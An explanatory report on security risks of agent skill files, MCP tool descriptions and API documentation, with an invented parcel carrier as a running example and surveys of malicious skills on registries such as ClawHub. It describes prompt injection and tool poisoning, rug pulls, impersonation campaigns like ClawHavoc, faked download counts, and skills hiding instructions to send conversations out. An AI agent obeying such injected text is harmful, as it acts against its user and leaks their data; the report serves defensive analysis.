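# Security risks of the skill files and API descriptions that let AI agents use third-party services

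## How skill files and endpoint descriptions let an agent use a service

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling services over a network. A language model alone only produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model suggests steps and the user then opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. An agent takes those steps itself. Many of them involve a third-party service, which is a platform run by someone other than the agent's user or maker, such as a shop, a calendar or a parcel carrier.

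Developers cannot prepare a model in advance for every service, so agents read how to use a service when they need it. The text they read may be a skill file, which holds instructions for one kind of task; a tool description, which a server sends to explain one action it offers; or an endpoint description from the service's ordinary documentation, which covers what one address of the service does, accepts and returns. Relying on this text creates security risks because whoever writes it, or can change it later, gains some influence over what the agent does, and the agent usually acts with its user's rights.

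Wrenpost, a parcel carrier invented for this example, has a service with two endpoints. One reads a parcel's status, and the other redirects a delivery to a new address.

### What a skill contains, and when the agent reads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that several dozen agent products have adopted the format. Adopters include Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

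A skill is a folder. It must contain a text file with the name SKILL.md, the skill file, and it may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The skill file opens with a header of labelled fields and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields:

- The name has at most 64 characters, all of them lowercase letters, digits or hyphens, and must match the name of the folder.
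- The description has at most 1,024 characters. It should cover what the skill does and when to use it, with keywords that help an agent recognise a suitable task.

Four more fields are optional: a license, a compatibility note (for example, that the skill needs network access), free-form metadata such as a version number, and allowed-tools, an experimental list of pre-approved tools. The instructions after the header have no required format. The specification advises authors to write whatever helps an agent do the job.

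A skill file for Wrenpost could be this short:

```
---
name: wrenpost-parcels
description: Looks up Wrenpost parcels and redirects deliveries.
  Use when the user asks where a parcel is or wants it sent elsewhere.
---

Send the user's Wrenpost key with every request.

To look up a parcel:      GET /parcels/{number}
To redirect a delivery:   POST /parcels/{number}/redirect
                          with the field new_address

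Ask the user to confirm the new address before redirecting.
For the meaning of status codes, read references/statuses.md.
```

When an agent starts up, its program copies only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the text a model reads before any conversation. This first stage uses about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. The rest of each skill stays on disk.

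Now the user asks whether parcel WP-4471 will arrive before Friday, and the model has to decide whether any installed skill is relevant. Li and colleagues write this decision as a function r(q, mᵢ), which equals 1 if skill i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Here q is the user's request and mᵢ is the skill's name and description. The model judges relevance from the wording of the description rather than by a fixed rule. The skill's author chooses that wording and can write it to encourage agents to pick the skill more often.

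Wrenpost's description fits the question, so the second stage begins and the agent reads the whole skill file into its context, which is all the text the model has before it as it works. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines. With the file in context, the agent can write the request:

```
GET /parcels/WP-4471
Authorization: Bearer <the user's Wrenpost key>
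```

The service replies:

```
{ "number": "WP-4471", "status": "D2", "expected": "2026-12-10" }
```

The skill file doesn't define D2, but it names a file that does. Opening that file is the third stage, in which the agent loads bundled files only when the task requires them. D2 means that the parcel has reached the local depot, and the agent tells the user to expect it on Thursday 10 December.

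The worked example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill for PDF documents, runs the same way. The skill has two extra files, one of them about filling in forms. Claude reads the skill file and, because the task involves a form, opens the forms file. The skill also includes a script that extracts the fields from a PDF, which Claude can run without loading the script or the PDF into its context. That saves tokens and gives repeatable results. It also means, as Li and colleagues point out, that the model receives the script's output without the code that produced it. If Wrenpost's skill had come with a lookup script, the agent would have received the parcel's status but no information about what else the script did on the user's machine.

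### How MCP lists and calls tools

With a skill, the agent reads prose instructions and writes the request itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives the exchange a fixed format in which servers offer agents tools along with their descriptions. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. Now each application and each tool only has to support MCP.

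The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. Its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. The project aims to publish the next version on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

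Three parties take part in a call: the model, the server, and the client, which is the part of the agent's program that exchanges messages with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the relevant chapter of the specification, sets out the order of events. The client first sends a request with the label tools/list, and the server returns its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool takes. An entry may also have a display title, icons, a schema for the output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is a trusted one. Wrenpost's first entry might be:

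```
{
  "name": "get_parcel_status",
  "description": "Returns a parcel's status and expected delivery date",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "number": { "type": "string", "description": "Parcel number" }
    },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

A second entry, redirect_delivery, would take a parcel number and a new address.

The client places these entries in the model's context. When the user asks about WP-4471, the model picks get_parcel_status and fills in the number. It sends nothing itself. The client turns the model's choice into a message to the server (a real one also carries some routine metadata):

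```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_parcel_status",
    "arguments": { "number": "WP-4471" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the parcel and answers:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "At the local depot. Expected Thursday 10 December."
    }],
    "isError": false
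  }
}
```

The client hands that text to the model, which answers the user.

A server may respond to a call by requesting further input. Before redirecting a parcel, for example, Wrenpost's server could request that the user confirm the new address. The client would collect the answer and resend the original call with the answer attached. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the design of that check to the client's developer.

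The July version dropped the opening handshake that earlier versions required. Each request now identifies the client and the protocol version, and a server's tool list comes with a limit on how long the client may keep a copy (five minutes in the specification's sample). Because the list can change, an agent that connects to Wrenpost next month may read different descriptions from the ones its user looked at today.

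### Documentation as a third route

An agent that can fetch a web page and send a request needs neither format. Most services already publish documentation for human programmers, and a model can read it too. Wrenpost's page on redirection might run:

```
POST /parcels/{number}/redirect
Changes the delivery address of a parcel.
Accepts: new_address (text, required)
Returns: the new expected delivery date
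Works once per parcel.
```

The agent can build a correct request from those five lines. The last line may also lead it to double-check the address, since there is no second attempt.

ChatGPT Plugins, an early scheme for connecting models to services that OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, required each service to describe its endpoints in OpenAPI, a machine-readable notation. The model could request only the operations in that description, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it. Li and colleagues say the scheme failed partly because writing such a description took programming skill, and partly because a list of typed operations couldn't express a procedure with many steps. MCP and then skills removed those limits, along with the compulsory review. Free-form documentation has the fewest limits, because it doesn't confine the agent to the requests it describes.

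In practice the routes overlap, since a skill is often API documentation with a header added. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention for services to publish their own skills at a fixed address where any agent can find them. The internet company Cloudflare leads the convention. Each entry in the index gives a skill's name, description, location and digest, which is a short string computed from the file so that readers can detect changes to it.

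### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

Much of the published evidence about skills comes from OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, and the sites around it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and works with models from several companies. Its skills follow the Agent Skills format. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

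ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry, a catalogue that users install skills from. A skill's publisher is the person or account that adds it to the registry. Each listing shows the results of automated security scans.

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. Agents post, comment and vote, while humans are only supposed to watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

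Moltbook used a skill file to let agents sign themselves up. The software developer Simon Willison described the site as one that "bootstraps itself using skills". Its homepage gave owners a sentence to send to their agent, asking it to read the skill file and follow the instructions. The agent then signed up and returned a link, and the owner claimed the account with a public post. After that, according to the German broadcaster DW, the agent posts through the site's programming interface, which has no button for a human to press.

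One copy of the skill in the ClawHub registry, *moltbook*, mostly documents the endpoints for registering, posting, commenting and voting, with sample commands and advice on where to store the key. Another copy, *Moltbook*, also instructs agents to fetch more files from the site and follow them, so the site's operator can change the instructions later.

### Why a model can't reliably tell documentation from commands

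A programmer who reads Wrenpost's documentation can easily separate what it explains about the service from what their employer wants done. Older software enforces a similar separation by design. Li and colleagues compare skills with SQL, the database query language. In a parameterised query, the command and the values that users type in travel through separate channels, so the database cannot execute a value as part of the command. A language model receives the system prompt, the skill file, the user's question and the service's reply as text through a single channel, so the surrounding program has no firm basis for preventing some of that text from acting as an instruction.

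Telling the model to treat documentation as information only is not enough, since documentation is useful to an agent largely because it steers the agent's actions. For example, "Ask the user to confirm the new address" is a sensible instruction. The MCP specification relies on the same effect. It suggests that a server that keeps shopping baskets for 24 hours state that limit in the tool description, so that the model can take it into account. It also has clients pass error messages to the model so that the model can correct its next call.

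The text versions of the Agent Skills specification, the MCP chapter on tools and OpenClaw's page on skills all open with the same instruction to fetch an index of the documentation before exploring further. This instruction is harmless and probably helpful, but it comes from a third party and is addressed to any agent that reads the page. A harmful instruction could have the same grammar. The difference is whether the user would want the agent to obey, which the agent can't determine from the text.

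An injected instruction is text that someone places in what an agent reads to make the agent act against its user's wishes. For Wrenpost, it could be in the skill file, on the documentation page, or in a tool description, which is usually called tool poisoning. It could also be in a reply from Wrenpost. If Wrenpost let senders attach a note to a parcel, a stranger could write an instruction to the agent in that note without controlling Wrenpost's skill or servers.

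Models do not always obey what they read. Li and colleagues note that when a skill's instruction conflicts with the user's request, the outcome depends on the model and the program around it, and that models have responded differently to identical attacks. A model's resistance to a skill's instructions is therefore too inconsistent to rely on.

The same authors rate the three connection schemes on how well they separate instructions from data: ChatGPT Plugins separated them by design, MCP does so partly, and skills do so least well. The ranking is a judgement about the designs, not an experimental result, but the Wrenpost example supports it. An MCP server receives the parcel number in a labelled field, whereas a skill's instructions are entirely prose. In one respect the gap is narrower than the ratings suggest, because an MCP tool's description is also prose, and the model relies on it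 to choose a tool.

Li and colleagues also argue that skills have unusual authority, equal to that of the system prompt. This is true of skill names and descriptions, which Anthropic confirms are loaded into the system prompt at startup. The case is weaker for the full instructions, which the agent reads from a file later. Their authority probably varies between programs.

A malicious skill is one its author built to do harm, while a vulnerable skill has a weakness that others could exploit, whatever its author intended. For example, a well-meant Wrenpost skill that had the agent follow any advice in a sender's note would be vulnerable but not malicious.

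### What the agent has the power to do

The damage an injected instruction can cause depends on the agent's powers, which come partly from credentials. A credential is a secret, such as an API key or token, that proves to a service who is calling. Wrenpost's server can check that a request carries the user's key, but not whether the user wanted the request or a line in some document prompted it.

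Each credential has a scope, the set of actions it permits. If the user's key covers only status lookups, an attempt to redirect a parcel fails no matter what the agent has read. MCP lets a server apply scopes earlier, by listing only the tools that the caller's credential covers. The credential doesn't have to pass through the model. OpenClaw, for instance, can supply a skill's key to the program on the user's computer for a single run, and it advises users to keep secrets out of prompts and logs.

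Scopes limit what the agent can do at Wrenpost, but not what it can do on the user's own machine. Li and colleagues use A for the set of all actions open to the agent (handling files, reaching the network, starting programs) and Dᵢ for the actions that skill i declares. The Agent Skills format doesn't require Dᵢ to be complete, and it doesn't require the agent's program to restrict a skill to the actions it declares. A skill can therefore direct the agent to take any action in A, including the undeclared ones, A \ Dᵢ. The Wrenpost skill declares two requests to one carrier, but if the agent can also read every document in the user's home folder, the skill can direct it to do that too.

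The size of A depends on the set-up. When a developer uses a skill file through Anthropic's programming interface, it runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same file can run with all of the user's local privileges, although Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. The Wrenpost skill can therefore be safe for some users but not for others.

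### The order of the work

Someone who wants to connect an agent to Wrenpost, or to judge whether a colleague did it safely, would start before installing anything, by estimating how likely a listed skill is to be harmful and checking who published it. They would then read the skill file and tool descriptions for injected instructions. Because reading them doesn't show how a particular model will react, the next step is to test the agent against harmful descriptions. Permissions and credentials need settling before the first real call. Someone also has to guard against a publisher or server changing the text after approval, which security researchers often call a rug pull. Wrenpost, for its part, has to establish which agent is calling and for whom. Joining a platform such as Moltbook comes last and draws on all the earlier steps, since the agent also reads what thousands of other people's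 agents have written there.

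## Estimating how likely a listed skill is to be harmful

A Wrenpost customer searches a registry for a parcel skill and finds three, all from unfamiliar publishers. Before reading them, the customer would benefit from knowing how often listed skills are harmful. Published estimates range from about 1 in 600 to more than 1 in 4. Most of that range is due to researchers counting different things, and much of the rest is due to a few people uploading malicious skills in bulk.

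### Counts of vulnerable skills

The figure of more than 1 in 4 comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills from public code repositories and don't require a security review. They kept 31,132 after dropping duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, skills that weren't in English, and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared.

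Two automated scanners flagged 12,847 of the skills as possibly vulnerable. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed each flagged skill and classified 8,126 as vulnerable, or 26.1% of all the skills scanned.

"Vulnerable" here includes code written to steal data, careless code that somebody else could exploit, and habits that are merely risky, such as requesting more file access than the task needs. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the whole sample) had only low-severity problems. A typical one is a dependency with no fixed version, which makes the skill download the newest release of a software package even if that release is bad. Another 8.1% had medium-severity problems. The remaining 5.2% had high-severity problems, such as disguised code or the collection of credentials, which the authors say strongly suggest malicious intent.

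That reading of the 5.2% is probably too strong. When the authors examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Security-testing tools are part of the problem, because a tool that finds exposed passwords has to search for them. The pipeline flagged 67.4% of the skills in that category, but the authors lowered their estimate to 21.4% after a manual check.

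They also tested the pipeline on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. Allowing for these errors, they estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

Skills that came with scripts were vulnerable 40.6% of the time, compared with 24.2% for skills made only of instructions, a result the Wrenpost customer can easily use. The "2.12× more likely" in the abstract is a ratio of odds; the ratio of the two rates is about 1.7. Recent maintenance made no significant difference.

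In a similar exercise, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2026) scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February 2026, along with the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh. They all work at Snyk, a security company. Their scanner combines fixed rules with language models that assess the text. The last column below gives the rates among 76 ClawHub skills that the team manually confirmed as malicious.

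| What the detector looks for | Severity | All of ClawHub | Top 100 on skills.sh | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Critical | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe handling of credentials | High | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Secrets written into the skill | High | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
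| Reading third-party content | Medium | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Fetching code or instructions from elsewhere | Medium | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| Changing system services | Medium | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |

At least one critical detector fired on 534 ClawHub skills, or 13.4%.

Some detectors are much more useful than others for judging whether a skill is malicious. Direct access to money was nearly as common across ClawHub as among the malicious skills, so that flag alone is weak evidence of malice. Reading third-party content is often a skill's whole purpose, and a Wrenpost skill that reads senders' notes would correctly trigger that detector. The critical detectors seem far better at distinguishing malicious skills, but the comparison overstates their performance because Snyk chose the confirmed malicious skills from those its detectors had already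 flagged.

### Counts of malicious skills

Yi Liu, a lead author of the January paper, studied the same two registries again with a different team to distinguish deliberately malicious skills from carelessly made ones. Their February paper, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifies a skill as malicious only if it does something harmful, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its construction suggests deliberate abuse.

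Researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials, and watched what it did to files and where it sent data. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection, or 1 skill in 627. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

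The January study's high-severity rate of 5.2% is more than thirty times the February study's malicious rate, although the two studies covered the same registries about a month apart. Someone installing skills who took 5.2% as the share of malware would greatly overestimate it.

The 0.16% rate is a minimum. A recheck of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects found missed attacks in 1.9% of them. Scaled up, that would add about 78 skills and raise the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that didn't go off within the time limit. If all of those hid attacks too, the rate would be about 4.2%, but code that stays dormant for a minute can also be harmless. The researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills, because nothing in them had matched a pattern.

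Two larger surveys found rates close to the February figure. The March paper *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of these, or 0.27% of all those scanned. The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It classed 25,000 as suspicious (2.8%) and over 3,000 as malicious (0.33%). ESET first separates skills that look benign from those that need closer analysis, then tags each file by what it can do, such as accessing credentials or downloading other tools.

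In July 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) described ESET's findings as a big rise in malicious and suspicious toolsets. ESET's count of malicious skills grew from about 600 to over 3,000, but the number of skills in circulation was also growing fast, so the count could have risen fivefold without any change in the likelihood that a given skill was malicious.

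On ClawHub the rates were much higher. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills listed there and classified 341 (11.9%) as malicious. The researcher Oren Yomtov worked on the audit with an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Underhill (2026) reported the result on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. The day before, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) had announced hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills without giving a total. The antivirus company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group.

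Snyk's 76 confirmed skills, by contrast, are only 1.9% of its 3,984.

| Survey | What it sampled | Skills | Counted as malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February | Two community registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, by March 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May 2026 | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% |
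| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | Everything ClawHub had hosted by 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, first count | Skills listed on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub by 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |

### Why the rates differ

Snyk and Koi studied the same registry in the same week, but Koi's rate of malicious skills is six times Snyk's. The main reason seems to be that Snyk hadn't finished checking its results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they had no time to review every flagged skill by hand, so Snyk's rate counts only the 76 they had confirmed as malicious. If all 534 skills with a critical flag were malicious, the rate would be 13.4%. Koi's rate falls between that and Snyk's confirmed rate. Snyk and Koi probably identified many of the same skills. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9%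 of ClawHub, or about 430 skills, and 335 of Koi's 341 belonged to ClawHavoc, a campaign that got users to install malware disguised as a required download.

The more readily a scanner flags skills, the more its count of flagged skills exceeds the number that reviewers confirm. Reviewers confirmed 3.7% of the flagged skills in the February study and 65% in *MalSkills*. A headline about "suspicious" or "critical" skills is therefore hard to interpret until someone has checked a sample of them.

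The two companies also used different denominators. Koi counted the skills available to install at the time. Snyk used an upload history that included skills ClawHub had already removed, and only 8 of its 76 were still available when the report appeared on 5 February. The upload history is a better record of what attackers attempted, but the live listings are more relevant to someone about to install a skill.

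Deletions also matter for the January study. The 7,353 deleted skills made up 17.3% of the skills Liu, Wang and colleagues collected, and malicious skills were probably over-represented among them, since users and registries remove those first.

Mass uploads distort the estimates most. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first count would be 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is within the range of the large surveys. Those surveys also include bulk uploaders. A single publisher impersonating 85 brands accounts for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed in February. Snyk found one party with more than 40 near-identical skills, and counts renamed copies separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same fake-prerequisite trick in 607 of the 703 malicious skills it gathered from public ClawHub repositories, and attributes the pattern to a few large campaigns.

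A registry's rate of harmful skills can jump within days because one person wrote an upload script, and it can fall as quickly when a moderator deletes that person's account. Even so, an estimate of the risk to ClawHub's users in early February should include the campaign's 335 copies, because they appeared in search results alongside the other skills. Leaving them out gives a rate of 0.24%, which understates the risk at that time.

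Some counts can't show how likely a listed skill is to be malicious, because they cover only skills submitted for checking. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) notes that VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, analysed 35,878 submitted skills in October 2026. The malicious share of submissions depends on who sends files in and why. It rises when people submit skills that worry them and falls when new listings are checked routinely.

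Other reports give only the number of malicious skills. In the latest, the security company Acronis counted over 575 OpenClaw skills that delivered malware (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). That is good evidence that the problem continued after February, but without the number of skills examined, it doesn't show whether an average skill has become safer or more dangerous.

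Nearly all the company counts come from firms that sell protection against what they counted, including Snyk, Koi, ESET, Bitdefender and Acronis. Snyk recommends its own scanner in its report, and Koi announces a skill-checking tool in its report and ends with a sales pitch. The Decoder reports that OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal after VirusTotal flagged the malicious skills, so VirusTotal also has a stake. University researchers did most of the work in the two Liu studies, although Yi Liu's affiliation on the January paper is Quantstamp, a blockchain security company.

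Snyk's commercial interest is more evident in its publicity than in its data. The technical report separates 76 confirmed malicious skills from 1,467 with some kind of security issue. The headline of the company's blog post, *Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads*, describes all 1,467 as malicious. It also presents the overall issue rate, 36%, as the rate of prompt injection, which the report's detector found in 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

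### What the figures mean for one installation

In the same blog post, Snyk (2026) tells anyone who installed a skill in the past month that there is "a 13% chance it contains a critical security flaw". That would be true if every critical flag were correct and the person had picked the skill at random from everything ClawHub had ever hosted, including deleted skills, which hardly anyone does.

The rates of malicious skills need the same care, but they still show how risk grows with the number of skills installed. If a share p of skills is malicious and someone installs n of them at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten skills, the chance is 1.6% at the February study's rate, 17.5% at Snyk's and 72% at Koi's first count. Even a low rate can become a substantial risk for a company whose staff install hundreds of skills.

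People search for skills rather than installing them at random, and attackers target popular searches. Koi's first count included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, but no parcel trackers. The Wrenpost customer was therefore probably safer than the 11.9% figure suggests, and someone looking for a cryptocurrency wallet tracker was in more danger. That advantage may not have lasted. By 16 February, Koi had seen the campaign spread through every category it was already tracking and had found about 25 new kinds of malicious skill, including PDF tools and fake security scanners.

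The figures also go out of date quickly. Liu, Chen and colleagues later found 12.6 times as many skills as in their January snapshot, and ClawHub now has VirusTotal's scans as well as its own moderation. But scanning hasn't removed all the malware from the registries. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across ClawHub, skills.sh and a third registry, and all three advertise security checks.

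For a parcel skill on a large registry, a sensible starting estimate is a few chances in a thousand that the author means harm. The estimate should be far higher if the registry is new or attackers are currently targeting it in a campaign. The chance that the skill has some security weakness is about one in four, though most such weaknesses do harm only if someone else exploits them. These estimates apply before the customer opens the file, and what the customer learns about this particular skill should soon outweigh them.

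### Why popularity is weak evidence

Suppose one of the three Wrenpost skills has thousands of downloads and the other two have a handful. Most people would choose the popular one, and some evidence supports that choice. Liu and colleagues found in January that 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (public endorsements by users) were vulnerable, compared with 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. Both rates are well above the study's 26.1% average, so they must describe a subset of the skills, perhaps the sample of 1,218 that the researchers sorted by category, where the overall rate was 38.7%. The difference is real but modest, and it concerns weaknesses in general, so it doesn't show that popular skills are less often malicious.

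Snyk flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh as critical. At ClawHub's rate, it would have flagged about 13. But the two groups differ in both registry and popularity, and Snyk didn't scan the rest of skills.sh, so we can't tell which factor explains the difference. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out malware at the rates found in the big surveys. At a rate of 0.3%, 100 randomly chosen skills would usually contain none.

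However, attackers can fake popularity or earn it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills with significant counts before removal. One had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk engineer identified it on 2 February, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026). ClawHub removed it the next day, and a renamed variant appeared within hours. The January study describes a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads that collected its users' credentials, and a code review assistant with 312 stars that contained hidden instructions to send conversations to an outside address.

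The largest case came in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by the security company Zenity, which found that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Even if every download was genuine, some may have been of a harmless version.

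## Checking who published a skill or tool

The customer has three Wrenpost skills to choose from, and nothing so far shows that Wrenpost made any of them. Outsiders often write skills for services they have no connection with, and many of those skills are useful. The danger is an outsider who poses as Wrenpost, because people will give Wrenpost a key or install an extra program at its request when they wouldn't do either for a stranger.

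An attacker can pose as a trusted publisher simply by choosing a similar package name. In June 2026 someone published a package called mcp-server-postgres on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, which also carries many MCP servers. The name closely resembled that of the official server for the Postgres database but lacked its owner's prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package sent out the computer's name as soon as it was installed.

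Other impostors use misspelled names, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub" for ClawHub, or copy a real skill in full so that it reads and works like the original. Some take names that a project has given up. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that when OpenClaw dropped its first name, Clawdbot, in January 2026, attackers took the abandoned account names within hours and began impersonating the project.

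### O'Reilly's test skill and its fake downloads

O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, had just shown how easily a publisher can also fake popularity. He uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to ClawHub, promising to help people think like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked.

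ClawHub did not limit how often one person could add to a skill's download count, so O'Reilly wrote a script that raised his skill's count to over 4,000. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, dates the case to 26 January and reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, a figure that reflects O'Reilly's script rather than the number of people he fooled.

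ClawHub limited repeat downloads by then, but in March the security company Silverfort found a part of the site where the limits didn't apply. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test skill for Outlook email and calendars that reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. The number of users must be lower than 3,900, because one person can run a skill many times. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it.

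Leaving the choice to an agent didn't help. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, the agent picked the test skill because it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads.

### ClawHavoc

The largest known impersonation campaign on ClawHub began the day after O'Reilly's test, by MITRE's dating. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. The skill was a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. OpenSourceMalware, which found the campaign independently, counted 28 malicious skills by 29 January.

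Mass uploads started on 31 January. Antiy CERT reports that 386 skills were uploaded that day, 354 of them from one account, while OpenSourceMalware reports the same number over three days.

Besides the cryptocurrency and YouTube tools, Koi found 34 Polymarket bots, 28 supposed software updaters, and 17 skills for Google's office applications. Most of the names ended in five random characters, which let the attackers list the same skill dozens of times. The documentation looked professional and was 500–700 lines long. Antiy CERT believes it was probably written by AI. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers told users that they had to install a helper program before the skill would work.

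The helper was malware that recorded keystrokes on Windows and installed Atomic macOS Stealer on Macs. The stealer takes passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram chats, and criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro, another security company, confirmed that OpenClaw skills were spreading a new variant of the stealer.

Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, named it ClawHavoc, and at first counted 341 malicious skills. Four days later Antiy CERT counted 1,184. Its count was higher because it searched the registry's whole history, as Snyk had, and included every malicious skill it found. One was a fake weather assistant that Koi had kept separate from ClawHavoc. Koi's updated count, eleven days after Antiy CERT's, was still lower.

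Only twelve accounts published all 1,184 malicious skills, and two of those accounts published 1,067 of them. Checking a publisher's other uploads would therefore have exposed most of these skills, since few honest developers release hundreds of near-identical tools in a week.

ClawHub's staff had manually removed many of the skills by 3 February, but sixty from one publisher were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Steinberger added a reporting button, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than a few users reported. Antiy CERT called these measures necessary but far from sufficient.

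A few days later OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub when it was published and again each day. ClawHub would block skills flagged as malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones. OpenClaw also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser. It admitted in the announcement that a skill which misleads an agent in ordinary language won't match any virus signature. The campaign's malware did return. Unit 42 found that on 17 May one account published two skills that used the name of the charting service TradingView to deliver it.

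### The fake Postmark server

Postmark is a service that other companies' software uses to send email. It had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but hadn't published it on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free there. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it under that name. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. The Hacker News (2025) reported the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

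Koi, which discovered the extra line, describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. A background check would probably have reassured people. It would have shown who the publisher was, but not whether Postmark had authorised the package.

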